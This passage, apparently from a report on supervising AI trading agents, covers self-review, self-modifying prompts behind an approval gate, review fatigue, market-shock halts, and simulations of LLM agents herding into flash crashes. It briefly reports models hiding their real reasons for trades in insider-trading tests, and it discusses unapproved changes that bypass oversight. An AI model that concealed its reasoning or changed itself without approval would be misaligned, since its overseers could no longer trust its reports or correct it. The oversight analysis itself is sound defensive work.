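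Feng and colleagues say that 102 days are too few to measure Steward's skill, but the order records were enough to show that many of its orders went unfilled. Its operators could try to fix that problem without waiting 16 years.

### Judging a decision without being swayed by its result

Luck can make a sound decision lose money or a reckless one make money, so the reviewer needs to consider what the agent knew at the time. People find this difficult. In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019), luck affected participants' judgements of how much effort other people had made, even though they could see the effort perfectly. Letting participants choose whether to see the outcome didn't help, because they chose to look. Passing the judgement to independent third parties didn't help either.

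The owner should therefore have code hide the later prices until the reviewer has written down a verdict on each decision. The agent shouldn't choose which results to show, because people who controlled this information in the same experiment used it to reduce their punishments.

Steward has a language model agent, the Evening Analyst, review its trades every evening. The agent grades each trade correct, premature or wrong, and assigns every wrong purchase one of nine causes, such as chasing a rising price. It graded 134 of 163 sales (82%) correct.

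Feng and colleagues then used code to track the prices of the shares Steward had sold. They counted the shares in lots, which are batches bought together.

| How the sale happened | Lots | Profit when sold | Further gain by the end of the study | Average return over the next 20 days, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent decided to sell | 306 | $800 | $19,900 | +0.44 points |
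| A stop-loss order sold | 132 | $3,700 | $700 | +4.06 points |

The shares the agents chose to sell later gained about 25 times the profit Steward had made on them. Feng and colleagues conclude that code should do the grading, because the Evening Analyst's grades hid this cost.

An agent shouldn't grade its own work, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Evening Analyst. It graded sales from the previous two days, before most of the later gains. The market also rose over the period, so almost any sale looks like a mistake by the end. The ranking reverses in the 20-day figures, which show that the agents' sales were nearly neutral and the stop-loss orders sold too early.

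Code can calculate either measure without bias, but a person has to choose which one matters, preferably before seeing the results. Using either measure also means judging decisions by their outcomes, so a sale that avoided a 20% fall counts as a mistake if the price has recovered and risen further by the final day.

The reviewer can run one test without knowing later prices. Steward's form for each purchase already includes a condition that would prove the idea wrong, so the reviewer can check whether that condition occurred and whether the agent then sold. An agent that repeatedly sells before the condition occurs, or keeps holding afterward, isn't following its own reasoning, regardless of profit.

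Code can also check the facts an agent cites. Feng and colleagues extracted 254,094 numbers from 750 of Steward's written explanations, far more than any person could check, and traced 99.9% of them to the agents' inputs, prompts or calculations. Only three may have been invented. But a correct number can still support a bad argument, and the stated reason for a trade may not be the real one. In the insider-trading tests described earlier, models often concealed why they had traded.

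### Approving changes to the agent

Steward also proposes changes to itself. On the last trading day of each quarter, a language model called the Meta Reflector reads a code-generated summary of the past 90 days and suggests up to three edits to other agents' prompts. Each edit adds or removes one short instruction, and its justification must cite a number from the summary. A program called the gate then accepts or rejects each edit. It rejects, among other things, instructions that are too long, that nearly repeat an existing one, or that contain words such as "never" or "override". Each quarter's edits form a single revision, so the operators can undo them in one step.

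The gate checks an edit's form but cannot test whether the edit will work. To test that, Feng and colleagues use replay, in which they run an agent on recorded inputs with and without the edit and compare its decisions.

In the first cycle, at the end of June, the Meta Reflector found that 14 of the 20 purchases graded wrong had ignored a warning about the economy. It proposed an instruction to consider such warnings when deciding how much to buy. The gate rejected the instruction because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Replay later showed that the instruction would have done almost nothing, so it was right to reject it, although its length was irrelevant.

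By the next review, wrong purchases from this cause had fallen from 14 to 3, although Steward had never adopted the instruction. If it had, a reviewer would probably have credited the instruction with the improvement.

In the second cycle, on 30 September, the gate accepted and applied an edit instructing the Evening Analyst to recommend action on any stock it had recorded as a missed opportunity on three or more evenings. In replays of ten such evenings, run twice each, the agent used the requested format 5 times out of 20, compared with none before the edit. But it named only 25 of the 64 missed stocks, compared with 26 before. The instruction depended on a count of past misses that nobody had given the agent.

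Replay revealed this problem for about $16, but only after the edit had gone live. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a replay test to the gate, which seems clearly worth the money.

Steward can either write its proposals to a file for human approval or apply them itself. It wrote them to a file in the June cycle and applied them itself in the September cycle. The operators had also revised other prompts and the list of permitted stocks before the September cycle, so later trading records can't isolate the effect of the new instruction. When nothing is urgent, it is better to make one change at a time.

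In the design by Ang and colleagues, one agent can rewrite the other agents' code and instructions after each rebalancing period, using three years of forecasts and returns. A person must approve any change above a "materiality threshold", but the system can make smaller ones itself. It logs every change.

Over only three years, a strategy with an information ratio of 0.5 would have a t-statistic of just 0.87. The agent has somewhat more evidence than this suggests, because it examines forecasts for 18 asset classes, but many of these rise and fall together. It could easily rewrite a good forecasting method after a few unlucky years. Ang and colleagues accept that it will take time to find out whether its changes improve performance.

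The threshold is also useful only if it defines a material change well. In Wang's test, one added rule moved 30% of a portfolio out of shares, so the length of an edit doesn't reliably show its importance. The owner could use replay to measure how far an edit moves the allocation, and require approval above, say, two percentage points. The threshold should also apply to the running total of these moves. Otherwise, ten edits that each move shares by 1.5 points could take a portfolio from 60% to 75% in shares without anyone approving it.

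CFA Institute warns that an agent that rewrites itself may be most dangerous in a market crisis, when the pressure to adapt is greatest and the data are noisiest. A simple precaution is to ban self-modification during an emergency response.

### Changes that nobody approved

An approval process doesn't help if someone can go around it. Two Sigma, a large American investment firm, trades on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against the firm for not fixing weaknesses in the protection of those models until August 2023, although employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019.

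The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that from November 2021 to August 2023, Jian Wu, a Two Sigma employee, secretly altered at least fourteen models that he had created or helped create. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced original forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy other Two Sigma models. According to the complaint, this increased his pay by millions of dollars. It also made the firm trade in amounts and concentrations that it hadn't intended, which cost certain clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them. Wu also faces criminal charges.

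The alleged changes lasted for about 21 months, long enough for seven quarterly reviews. Slow faults can therefore last that long even at a sophisticated firm if nobody compares the model in use with the approved one. Code could make that comparison every day by checking a digital fingerprint of the live settings against a stored fingerprint of the approved ones. The person or agent that edits the model must not be able to edit the stored fingerprint. Comparing the models' forecasts with one another might also have revealed the copying.

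Dechert reports that most of the robo-advisers in the 2021 examinations limited who could edit their code and gave compliance staff advance notice of substantial changes. Many firms that rented their software said the supplier told them about changes.

An owner who uses a commercial language model depends on similar notice from the model's provider. The provider can update or withdraw the model while the owner's prompts and limits stay the same, so a fingerprint of the owner's files would not detect the change. After a model is withdrawn, the owner can't rerun an old decision to find out why the agent made it.

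Ang and colleagues recommend fixing the exact model version for each review cycle, testing the agent regularly on a standard set of cases, and saving the prompts, outputs and model version behind every decision. Each case needs several runs, because even an unchanged model's answers vary. When Feng and colleagues reran Steward's portfolio manager on the same inputs, the size of the typical purchase it proposed changed by 1.8 percentage points of the portfolio. A shift of two points after an update may therefore be noise, while a consistent shift of ten points in the same direction is probably a real change.

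Some systems change models by design. If a call to Steward's usual model fails repeatedly, the software switches to a model from another company. This keeps the system running, but a model the owner has barely tested could then make the morning's decisions. The standard test should cover the backup model too.

### Reviewers who approve without reading

The most serious objection to periodic review is that people stop paying attention when a system usually works. Ang and colleagues cite research from 2000 on operators who lose track of what is happening while monitoring an automated system. They warn that an investment committee could "rubber-stamp" its agents' recommendations and repeat failures seen in aviation and industry. The comparison is only an analogy, because pilots watch instruments continuously and a committee meets once a quarter. The committee has more time to think but less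 practice at noticing problems.

Direct evidence from finance is limited to individual cases. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of alerts without reading them all was under time pressure that a quarterly reviewer wouldn't face. The experiment by Brownback and Kuhn suggests a separate problem. Its participants judged badly even though they had all the information they needed, so closer attention alone would not have corrected them.

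Ang and colleagues' committee relies on a board memo written for people without technical training. It states the recommended allocation, the economic reasoning, the largest positions, the changes since the last review, the main risks, and whether the portfolio complies with the investment policy statement.

The agent acting as chief investment officer both chooses the portfolio and writes the memo, so a committee that reads nothing else sees only the agent's account of its own decision. Code should produce the list of missed targets and changed holdings, and the agent should supply only the explanations.

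A second AI model could also check the memo, although AI reviewers tend to endorse the work they check. Steward's risk manager, an AI agent, rejected only 4 of 90 plans but made 146 changes to them. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, its decisions reduced volatility from 15.0% to 11.9%, while the return rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.2%. These results come from one agent over five months, and nobody has shown that it would catch a fault shared by every model in the system.

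Ang and colleagues want the committee to record a response to each missed target. The response should be specific enough to check later, because "Noted" would satisfy the rule even if nobody had read the memo. For the 25.6% simulated drawdown, which missed its 25% target, a useful response might be "Accepted until the next review; reject anything above 27%." The committee could then compare next quarter's result with the 27% limit.

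An owner can also test the reviewers by adding invented faults to the records they receive, such as a purchase that contradicts its stated reason or a holding missing from the memo. If reviewers find nine out of ten, their approval is some evidence that the records are sound, but if they find only three, the owner should assume that they miss real faults at a similar rate and give the agent less money or tighter hard limits.

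## Automatic halts and forced sales in a market shock

Even a daily review is too slow for some losses. In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. An agent that trades on news could sell during a fall like that before its owner saw the headline, so the emergency response has to start without waiting for a person.

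The owner needs to choose both a trigger and a response. A halt can have a sensitive trigger, because the agent can usually place the same order ten minutes later. A forced sale is expensive to reverse if prices rebound, so it needs a trigger that rarely goes off by mistake.

### What should count as a shock

Wang and Saxena recommend treating three events as shocks: a price move of more than three standard deviations within a minute, a sudden widening of the gap between buying and selling prices, and a jump in volatility. A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical move. For shares with a yearly volatility of 16%, a standard deviation over one minute is about 0.05%, so a fall of more than about 0.15% within a minute would count as a shock.

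That trigger is very sensitive. If returns followed a bell curve, it would raise a false alarm about once every two trading days for a single stock, and about ten times a day for 20 stocks. At five standard deviations, each stock would raise a false alarm about once in 35 years. Real prices jump more often than a bell curve predicts, so false alarms would be more frequent at both thresholds, but a slightly looser threshold still removes most of them.

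Every kind of trigger has its own blind spot. The thresholds below are examples.

| Trigger | Example | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A fall of three standard deviations in a minute | Ordinary noise | A slow decline |
| Volatility | Daily moves twice their usual size | A sharp rise in prices | The first day of a crash |
| Liquidity | A gap between buying and selling prices five times its usual width | The first minutes after the market opens | A crash in which small orders still trade easily |
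| Portfolio loss | 3% in a day | A market fall that the agent handled correctly | A fall and rebound between two checks |
| Data quality | Two price sources that differ by more than 1% | A delayed feed in a calm market | The same error in both sources |

Portfolio loss is the trigger closest to what the owner cares about, but it can fire only when the code checks it. Steward's code checks for a 3% daily loss every 30 minutes and at each stage of the morning session, without a language model. A 16-minute crash could begin and end between two checks.

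If a faulty feed reports a $50 share at $5, the price, volatility and loss triggers may all go off, and a forced sale would then dump a sound holding. The data check should therefore run first and lead only to a halt, because the agent can't sell sensibly without knowing the price.

Wang and Saxena also distinguish ordinary falls, which have an identifiable cause such as poor earnings, from engineered crashes, for which people can't find a cause. The lack of an identifiable cause would make a poor trigger, because an engineered crash can have a clear but false explanation, as the Emulex crash did.

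A halt also needs a rule for ending. If the same threshold starts and ends it, price moves close to that threshold could switch the agent on and off repeatedly. The owner could set the halt to start at a move of three standard deviations and end only after ten minutes without a move larger than two.

### Halting, cancelling, reducing and selling

Suppose shares fall 25%. The $100,000 portfolio with 60% in shares drops to $85,000, which sets off its 15% drawdown trigger. It now holds $45,000 of shares and $40,000 of bonds. The table compares three responses, assuming that bond prices stay flat and any sale gets the current price.

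| Response | Value if shares fully recover | Value if shares fall another 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, keeping all the shares | $100,000 | $76,000 |
| Gradual cut, with half the shares sold before prices move again | $92,500 | $80,500 |
| Forced sale of all the shares | $85,000 | $85,000 |

The forced sale offers certainty only after it has gone through. If the shares sell for 5% less than the price that set off the trigger, the portfolio ends with $82,750. A gradual cut reduces this risk by splitting the order, but leaves the owner exposed to the market for longer. It is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants less risk and doesn't need to be fully in cash that day.

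Halting the agent doesn't necessarily cancel orders it has already placed. If it had a standing order to buy $5,000 of shares once they were 30% below their original price, that order would fill during the second fall and lose a further $714. A standing stop-loss order is a bigger problem because it can force a sale during the halt. The owner should decide in advance which orders to cancel. Feng and colleagues describe Steward's circuit breaker, which cancels open purchases and then sells the portfolio's holdings.

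### How three models reacted to a false headline

Wang and Saxena tested what GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash would do without such controls. In each case, the model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and had to buy, sell or hold. The shares were either newly bought or 3% below their purchase price, and their price had changed by between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes. Half the cases included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered 324 times.

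DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. They nearly always sold the whole holding. Other bad news, such as the chief executive's resignation, had a similar effect on DeepSeek and Luna, the two models that Wang and Saxena retested. A prompt in which a risk manager urged them to protect capital didn't prevent the sales.

The models differed much more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if its holding was losing money. These differences matter in a crash because an agent that ignores prices can start a crash but can't make it worse by reacting to the fall.

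Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold everything every time they received the Emulex press release. Two of the other hoaxes were a 2013 message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions on both.

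Gemini's caution could depend on whether it had seen the hoax before. When the 2013 message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often identified the message as a hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the researchers replaced his name with "the President". An owner who tested an agent only on famous hoaxes would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

The models had to answer with a single order and couldn't look for a second source, as a real agent with web access might. Selling some shares after news of an investigation can be reasonable, but selling everything on one unsourced report is a poor habit, and it becomes dangerous when many agents share it.

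### From individual sales to a crash

Wang and Saxena next built a simulated market with up to 800 agents, which bought and sold as often as the models had in the tests. The simulation covered an hour of trading in one stock, worth $100. Each agent managed 300 shares for one investor and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other traders, who knew the stock's true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

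These buyers largely determine how far the price falls. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, so the price drops to about $97.50, where the buyers want 200 a second. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%. Selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, to imitate the American "flash crash" of 2010, made it fall 9.2%.

Four hundred agents also hold 120,000 shares, but after the false headline they sell them within about four minutes. Those sales alone would push the price down by about $6. Each agent also sells everything in one order, and in the simulation each sale moves the price more as the market becomes more volatile. The price fell by about 9.6% on average. With no agents in the market, the headline lowered it by 0.1%.

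The risk of a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena defined as a fall of at least 5%, rose abruptly with the number of agents. The false headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the investors lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, although the price recovered within minutes.

Even without an attacker, the ordinary sale of 120,000 shares became a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because the agents started selling once their holdings had lost money. In the larger crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%. Luna's agents had no effect in either case because they didn't sell in response to prices.

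When the 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the larger crash deepened to 35.9%, because they could sell earlier in the fall. The automatic halt needs to be fast, but using a faster language model does not replace it.

### Which controls stopped the crash

Wang and Saxena tested several controls. One halted new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three standard deviations in a minute. Another capped each agent's holding at 300 shares and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A third let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The exchange pause copied Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule that American exchanges apply to individual stocks.

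The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Larger crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt after a sudden fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmed news only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

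The halt worked well against all three shocks. The limits on each agent were weaker against the headline because agents sold before they had lost 3%. With those limits, 6% of the headline runs still ended in a flash crash. Checking news against a second source stopped the false headline completely but couldn't help when agents were reacting to prices. The check also fails if the second source copies the first. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in 88% of runs.

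When Wang and Saxena used stop-losses that made each agent sell after a 3% loss, instead of only stopping it from trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-losses, and those sales triggered more. Adding the halt didn't solve the problem, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both in place, the larger crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs.

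The exchange's pause rule did little because the agents' sales arrived over several minutes. The rule pauses trading when the price differs by more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If a stock falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower limit is about $91.96, so trading continues. In 300 runs with the false headline, across all three models, the rule never paused trading. In the larger crash, it paused trading about twice per run and made the crash less severe, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened it.

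Wang and Saxena tested the common objection that halts trap investors in a stock that should fall. They lowered the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and the limits on each agent, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

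The halt had a drawback in calm markets, where the agents' own trades could trigger it. With the threshold at three standard deviations, it stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, Gemini agents would be unable to place new orders for about 40% of the trading day. That would be intolerable for a day trader but would barely affect an agent that rebalances once a month. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and the falls stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their level without agents.

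### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The simulation almost guarantees that holding beats selling, because its buyers know the stock's true value and always bring the price back to it. Real investors don't know this value, and a real price decline can continue for months. An hour of simulated trading therefore can't show whether an owner should have sold at the start of a long decline.

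The stop-loss result also depends heavily on the chosen settings. In a calm simulated market, each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so selling all 120,000 at once lowers it by $48. The effect of each sale can grow fivefold as volatility rises, so it is unsurprising that the price falls by more than half. In a real market, a price that low would probably attract new buyers, so the size of the collapse is less credible than the way each sale sets off the next.

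Some of the other results held up well when Wang and Saxena tried 15 versions with different settings, including ones with more buyers, a mixture of all three models and differently sized holdings. In every version, the agents deepened the larger crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the halt and individual limits together kept every fall within 1.1 points of its level without agents. In a separate check, Luna made live decisions as its own sales moved the price, and the market crashed as often as before.

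The effect of the false headline depended most on timing. When agents made decisions at their own intervals of one to ten minutes, 400 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 13% of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, it was still 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented any crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Real agents don't share a clock, so the original numbers are probably too pessimistic, but differences in timing seem to raise the number of agents needed for a crash without removing the danger.

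A comparison with Robinhood also overstates how close the danger is. In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash every time. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September. But each simulated agent held $30,000 of one stock, while the average Robinhood agent account held about $1,250 in total. Together, the simulated agents held $45 million, or about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts in October. Matching them would take about 36,000 average accounts, all invested entirely in the same stock. That is unlikely for a large company's stock today, though a crash in a thinly traded stock would take far fewer accounts.

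### A rule that suits one portfolio

Steward's rule of selling everything after a 3% daily loss is very similar to the rule that caused the simulated collapses. Yet it greatly reduced the worst losses in Feng and colleagues' tests on past prices, particularly when the portfolio bought stocks that had recently risen. The two results are compatible because tests on past prices leave out the sale's effect on the market. That omission is reasonable for one $100,000 portfolio but not for thousands of portfolios selling the same stock.

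So a forced sale can be a sensible choice for one owner but a bad default for all of a broker's customers. A broker that makes it the default anyway could at least vary the thresholds between customers, so that one customer's sale is less likely to trigger another's.

Whether the rule is good even for a single owner depends on how prices behave after a fall. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, measure this with the "stopping premium", the amount that a stop-loss rule adds to or subtracts from the average return:

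stopping premium = share of time out of the market × (return on the safe asset − return the portfolio would have earned during that time)

If past prices don't help predict future ones, the premium is always negative. For example, if shares are expected to return five percentage points a year more than cash, and the rule keeps the owner in cash 20% of the time, the rule costs one point of expected return a year. It may still reduce volatility, but so would holding fewer shares all the time.

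A stop-loss can raise returns if falls tend to continue. Kaminski and Lo show, in a simple model of this tendency, that the rule helps if the correlation between one period's return and the next is at least as large as the portfolio's Sharpe ratio for a period of the same length. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a monthly ratio of about 0.12, so a correlation of 0.12 between successive months would be enough. If prices tend to rebound, the rule does worse than it would with unpredictable prices.

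The rule can also help if markets switch between good and bad periods. Suppose shares return 12% a year in good periods and −20% in bad ones, while cash returns 2%. The rule at least breaks even if bad periods make up 31% or more of the time it spends in cash. This threshold is the 10-point gap between shares and cash in good periods, divided by the 32-point gap between shares in good and bad periods. A pessimistic owner will therefore find a stop-loss attractive even if it is often wrong, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the guess of −20%.

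Kaminski and Lo tested many stop-loss rules on American share and bond futures from 1993 to 2011. Rules that reacted to losses over a few days mostly lowered returns. Rules that used periods longer than a month did better, and in one case a monthly rule raised returns by 1.5% and reduced volatility by 5%. After a rule triggered a sale, the money went into government bond futures. Bond yields mostly fell over those years, so part of the gain may have come from rising bond prices.

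Other research also finds that stop-losses are better at reducing risk than at raising returns. Dai (2021) found that they reduced losses in American shares, especially in falling markets, but earned less on average than a portfolio designed to best balance risk and return. The fund manager Research Affiliates cites a 2009 study by Lei and Li that found trailing stops, which move up as the price rises, reduced risk more than fixed stops.

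This evidence counts against Steward's rule as a way to raise returns, since a one-day loss is an even shorter-term signal than the ones that did badly in Kaminski and Lo's study. The rule is more defensible as protection against a faulty agent, but a halt would protect against new mistakes without selling good holdings. Better evidence supports a slower rule, such as moving part of the portfolio into bonds after several months of losses. A slower rule also needs a condition for buying back, because without one the owner could stay in cash through the whole recovery. Kaminski and Lo's rule returns to shares after a single period with a high enough return.

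### When a halt is more dangerous than a sale

Leaving holdings in place is safest when the owner has paid for them in full. If the owner borrowed from the broker to buy them, the broker may sell them anyway. Suppose an owner has $100,000, borrows another $100,000 and buys $200,000 of shares. The broker requires the owner's equity, which is the value of the shares minus the loan, to be at least 25% of that value. After a 30% fall, the shares are worth $140,000 and the owner's equity is $40,000, or 28.6%. A further fall of 4.8% would take equity below 25% and let the broker sell shares without asking the owner.

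If the agent immediately sold $40,000 of shares and used the money to repay part of the loan, the remaining $100,000 of shares could fall 20% before reaching the broker's limit. A halt that blocked the sale would leave the owner with much less room for further losses. It is better not to borrow, but a policy that allows borrowing should also allow the agent to sell shares during a halt to repay the loan.

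Options that the agent has sold can be worse. The unprotected $100 put described earlier would lose $1,900 if the share price were $80 at expiry and $3,900 if it were $60. The loss keeps growing during a halt. A sold call loses money when the price rises, so a trigger that responds only to falling prices will not help. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that had sold unprotected options on natural gas before the price jumped 18% in 2018. The fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

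A halt can also interrupt a trade halfway. In the earlier example of a 30% fall in shares, the agent sells $7,200 of bonds and then buys $7,200 of shares. If the halt comes between the sale and the purchase, the portfolio holds $7,200 in cash. The owner misses a gain of about $3,100 if shares fully recover, but has taken on no extra risk. The order of trades matters far more with options. An agent that is halted after selling the $100 put but before buying its protection could lose $9,900 instead of $400. The agent should send both trades as a single order or buy the protection first.

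The agents' sales caused the simulated crashes, so a halt that blocked only purchases would have been useless. A halt should block sales too, and exempt only orders that repay borrowing, close an option the agent has sold or complete its protection. Code can check whether an order qualifies by calculating the worst possible loss before and after it. Sales of shares that the owner has paid for in full need no exemption.

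### Earlier crashes and correlated agents

Kaminski and Lo cite October 1987 as the kind of market change that makes investors want stop-losses. On 19 October that year, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, and automatic selling probably made the crash worse. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance similar to the constant-proportion rule described earlier. If prices had fallen that far before the investor could trade, any portfolio with a multiplier of 5 would have dropped below its floor.

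The quantitative funds that lost heavily in August 2007 held similar positions, so when some of them sold, the others lost money and had to sell too. Much of the price movement reversed within days, and the funds that had sold missed the recovery. An alarm based on the whole market would have been a poor guide because the losses were concentrated in the stocks that these funds had in common.

In March 2020, a limit based on volatility would have forced sales at a bad time. The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares, closed above 80 on 16 March. The $1,000 value-at-risk limit described earlier, which allowed $60,000 of shares at 16% volatility, would have allowed only $12,000 at 80%. Share prices reached their lowest point a week later and had recovered fully by August. A robo-adviser that followed such a limit and waited for volatility to return to normal would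 have missed much of the rebound.

Exchange pauses didn't prevent that crash either. American exchanges paused all share trading for 15 minutes on four days that month, and the S&P 500 still fell by about a third from its February peak. A pause gives people time to think and lets buyers return, but it can't undo the bad news that made people sell.

AI agents could recreate the same kind of selling without anyone telling them to. In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* described how advanced trading models might lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. A year later, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

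Using models from different companies may help less than owners expect. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. In the simulated market, mixing the three models reduced the larger crash from 17.3% to 12.8%, mainly because Luna's agents didn't sell on falling prices, but it did nothing to prevent the crash after the false headline.

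In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. Their experiment, Project Logos, has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

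The Bank's warnings became more specific in November, when Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that autonomous agents might also collude and make it harder for others to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee itself judged that these problems could arise even if every agent worked as intended. It also judged that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents.

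A survey by the Bank and the FCA supports that judgement. In October, 46% of the financial firms that completed the full survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, so the share of firms that let agents trade is probably smaller.

Forced selling can also happen without AI agents. The Bank of England found that investors amplified July's fall in AI-related shares by unwinding stretched positions and reducing their borrowing, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The damage did not spread to core markets. An owner whose agent holds those shares would face the same falling prices whether the other sellers were people or software.

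## Human intervention during a market shock

After an automatic halt stops the agent, a person can confirm the automatic response, extend the halt past its planned end, resume trading, or override the portfolio's allocation, for example by cutting shares from 60% to 40%. A person can also start a halt by hand if something looks wrong but no trigger has fired. This requires the same information as confirming an automatic halt.

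| Act | What the person needs to know | Who should have the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the halt | Whether the trigger reflected a real price or a data error, and which orders are still open | Anyone on duty |
| Extend the halt | Whether trading is still unusually expensive, or the cause of a fault still unknown | Anyone on duty, up to a time limit |
| Resume trading | Whether prices are reliable and the agent's records match the broker's | A named person, after a second person's check |
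| Override the allocation | The owner's finances and plans, and why the old target is now wrong | The owner or the investment committee |

The authority to halt or restart an agent should be harder to get when a mistake would cost more. If the owner has paid in full for every holding, an unnecessary halt usually costs little. In the earlier example, blocking the rebalancing purchase cost about $1,090 if shares recovered. Restarting a faulty agent, by contrast, puts up to $10,000 at risk with every order.

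An override can cost more than the halt. In the earlier example of a 25% fall, selling half the shares would give up $7,500 if prices recovered fully and save $4,500 if they fell another 20%. If those are the only two outcomes, selling beats holding on average only when the chance of a further fall is above 62.5%.

Time also limits what people can do. Wang and Saxena's simulated agents took about four minutes to sell everything after a false headline. Code can halt an agent within seconds, but someone who has to notice an alert, log in and work out what is wrong will rarely act within four minutes, and a committee may need hours just to meet. In a fast crash, people therefore can't prevent the first sales and can only decide what happens afterward.

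### Betterment after the Brexit vote

Betterment, an American robo-adviser, managed about $4.8 billion in June 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union. Futures on American shares fell by more than 5% overnight, triggering a brief pause in trading, HuffPost reported. Betterment's staff watched the futures and the European markets through the night and expected a very rough opening in New York on 24 June.

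The firm never traded in the first half-hour of the day, so its software would normally have started at 10:00. That morning the staff held it back until about 11:45, according to American Banker, or noon, according to other reports. This delayed trading by about an hour and three-quarters, or two hours at most. Most reports put the delay at two and a half hours, measured from the market's opening.

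Betterment delayed trading after the Brexit vote mainly because of the cost of trading. A spokesman told ThinkAdvisor for *Why Betterment Delayed Trading After Brexit Vote* (2016) that the firm resumed once the gaps between buying and selling prices had returned to acceptable levels. Staff also waited for the firms that normally quote prices to return, the queues of orders to settle and prices to stop jumping. The firm saw itself as an adviser with discretion over clients' money, and its client agreement allowed it to limit access in volatile markets. The delay also had a precedent, as the usual half-hour wait had kept clients out of a flash crash in August 2015.

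Communication was the worst-handled part of Betterment's trading halt. ThinkAdvisor reported that the firm emailed clients, but American Banker and InvestmentNews, in *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016), found that it emailed only the financial advisers who used its platform and told retail clients nothing. A Betterment spokesman said it didn't notify retail clients because they relied on the firm for day-to-day decisions. The chief executive, Jon Stein, later admitted that this practice needed to change, according to CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016).

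Rivals including Wealthfront and SigFig kept trading during Betterment's halt, and SigFig's chief executive argued that a firm should halt only when trades aren't executing properly, not because prices are down. Michael Kitces, whose network of advisers used Betterment, asked why the halt lasted until nearly noon when most of the selling was over in half an hour. Aaron Klein, who ran a risk-analysis company, thought the halt was defensible for retail clients but objected that it locked out financial advisers, who had hired the platform to carry out their trades.

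The most serious criticism seems to be CFA Institute's, that Betterment's client agreement did not specify what would start or end a trading halt, so clients couldn't predict either. Betterment had also never suspended trading this way before, even on days that may have been more volatile. A critic in Finance Magnates' *What Betterment's Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo Advisors* asked whether the firm would have stayed closed longer if the market had kept falling.

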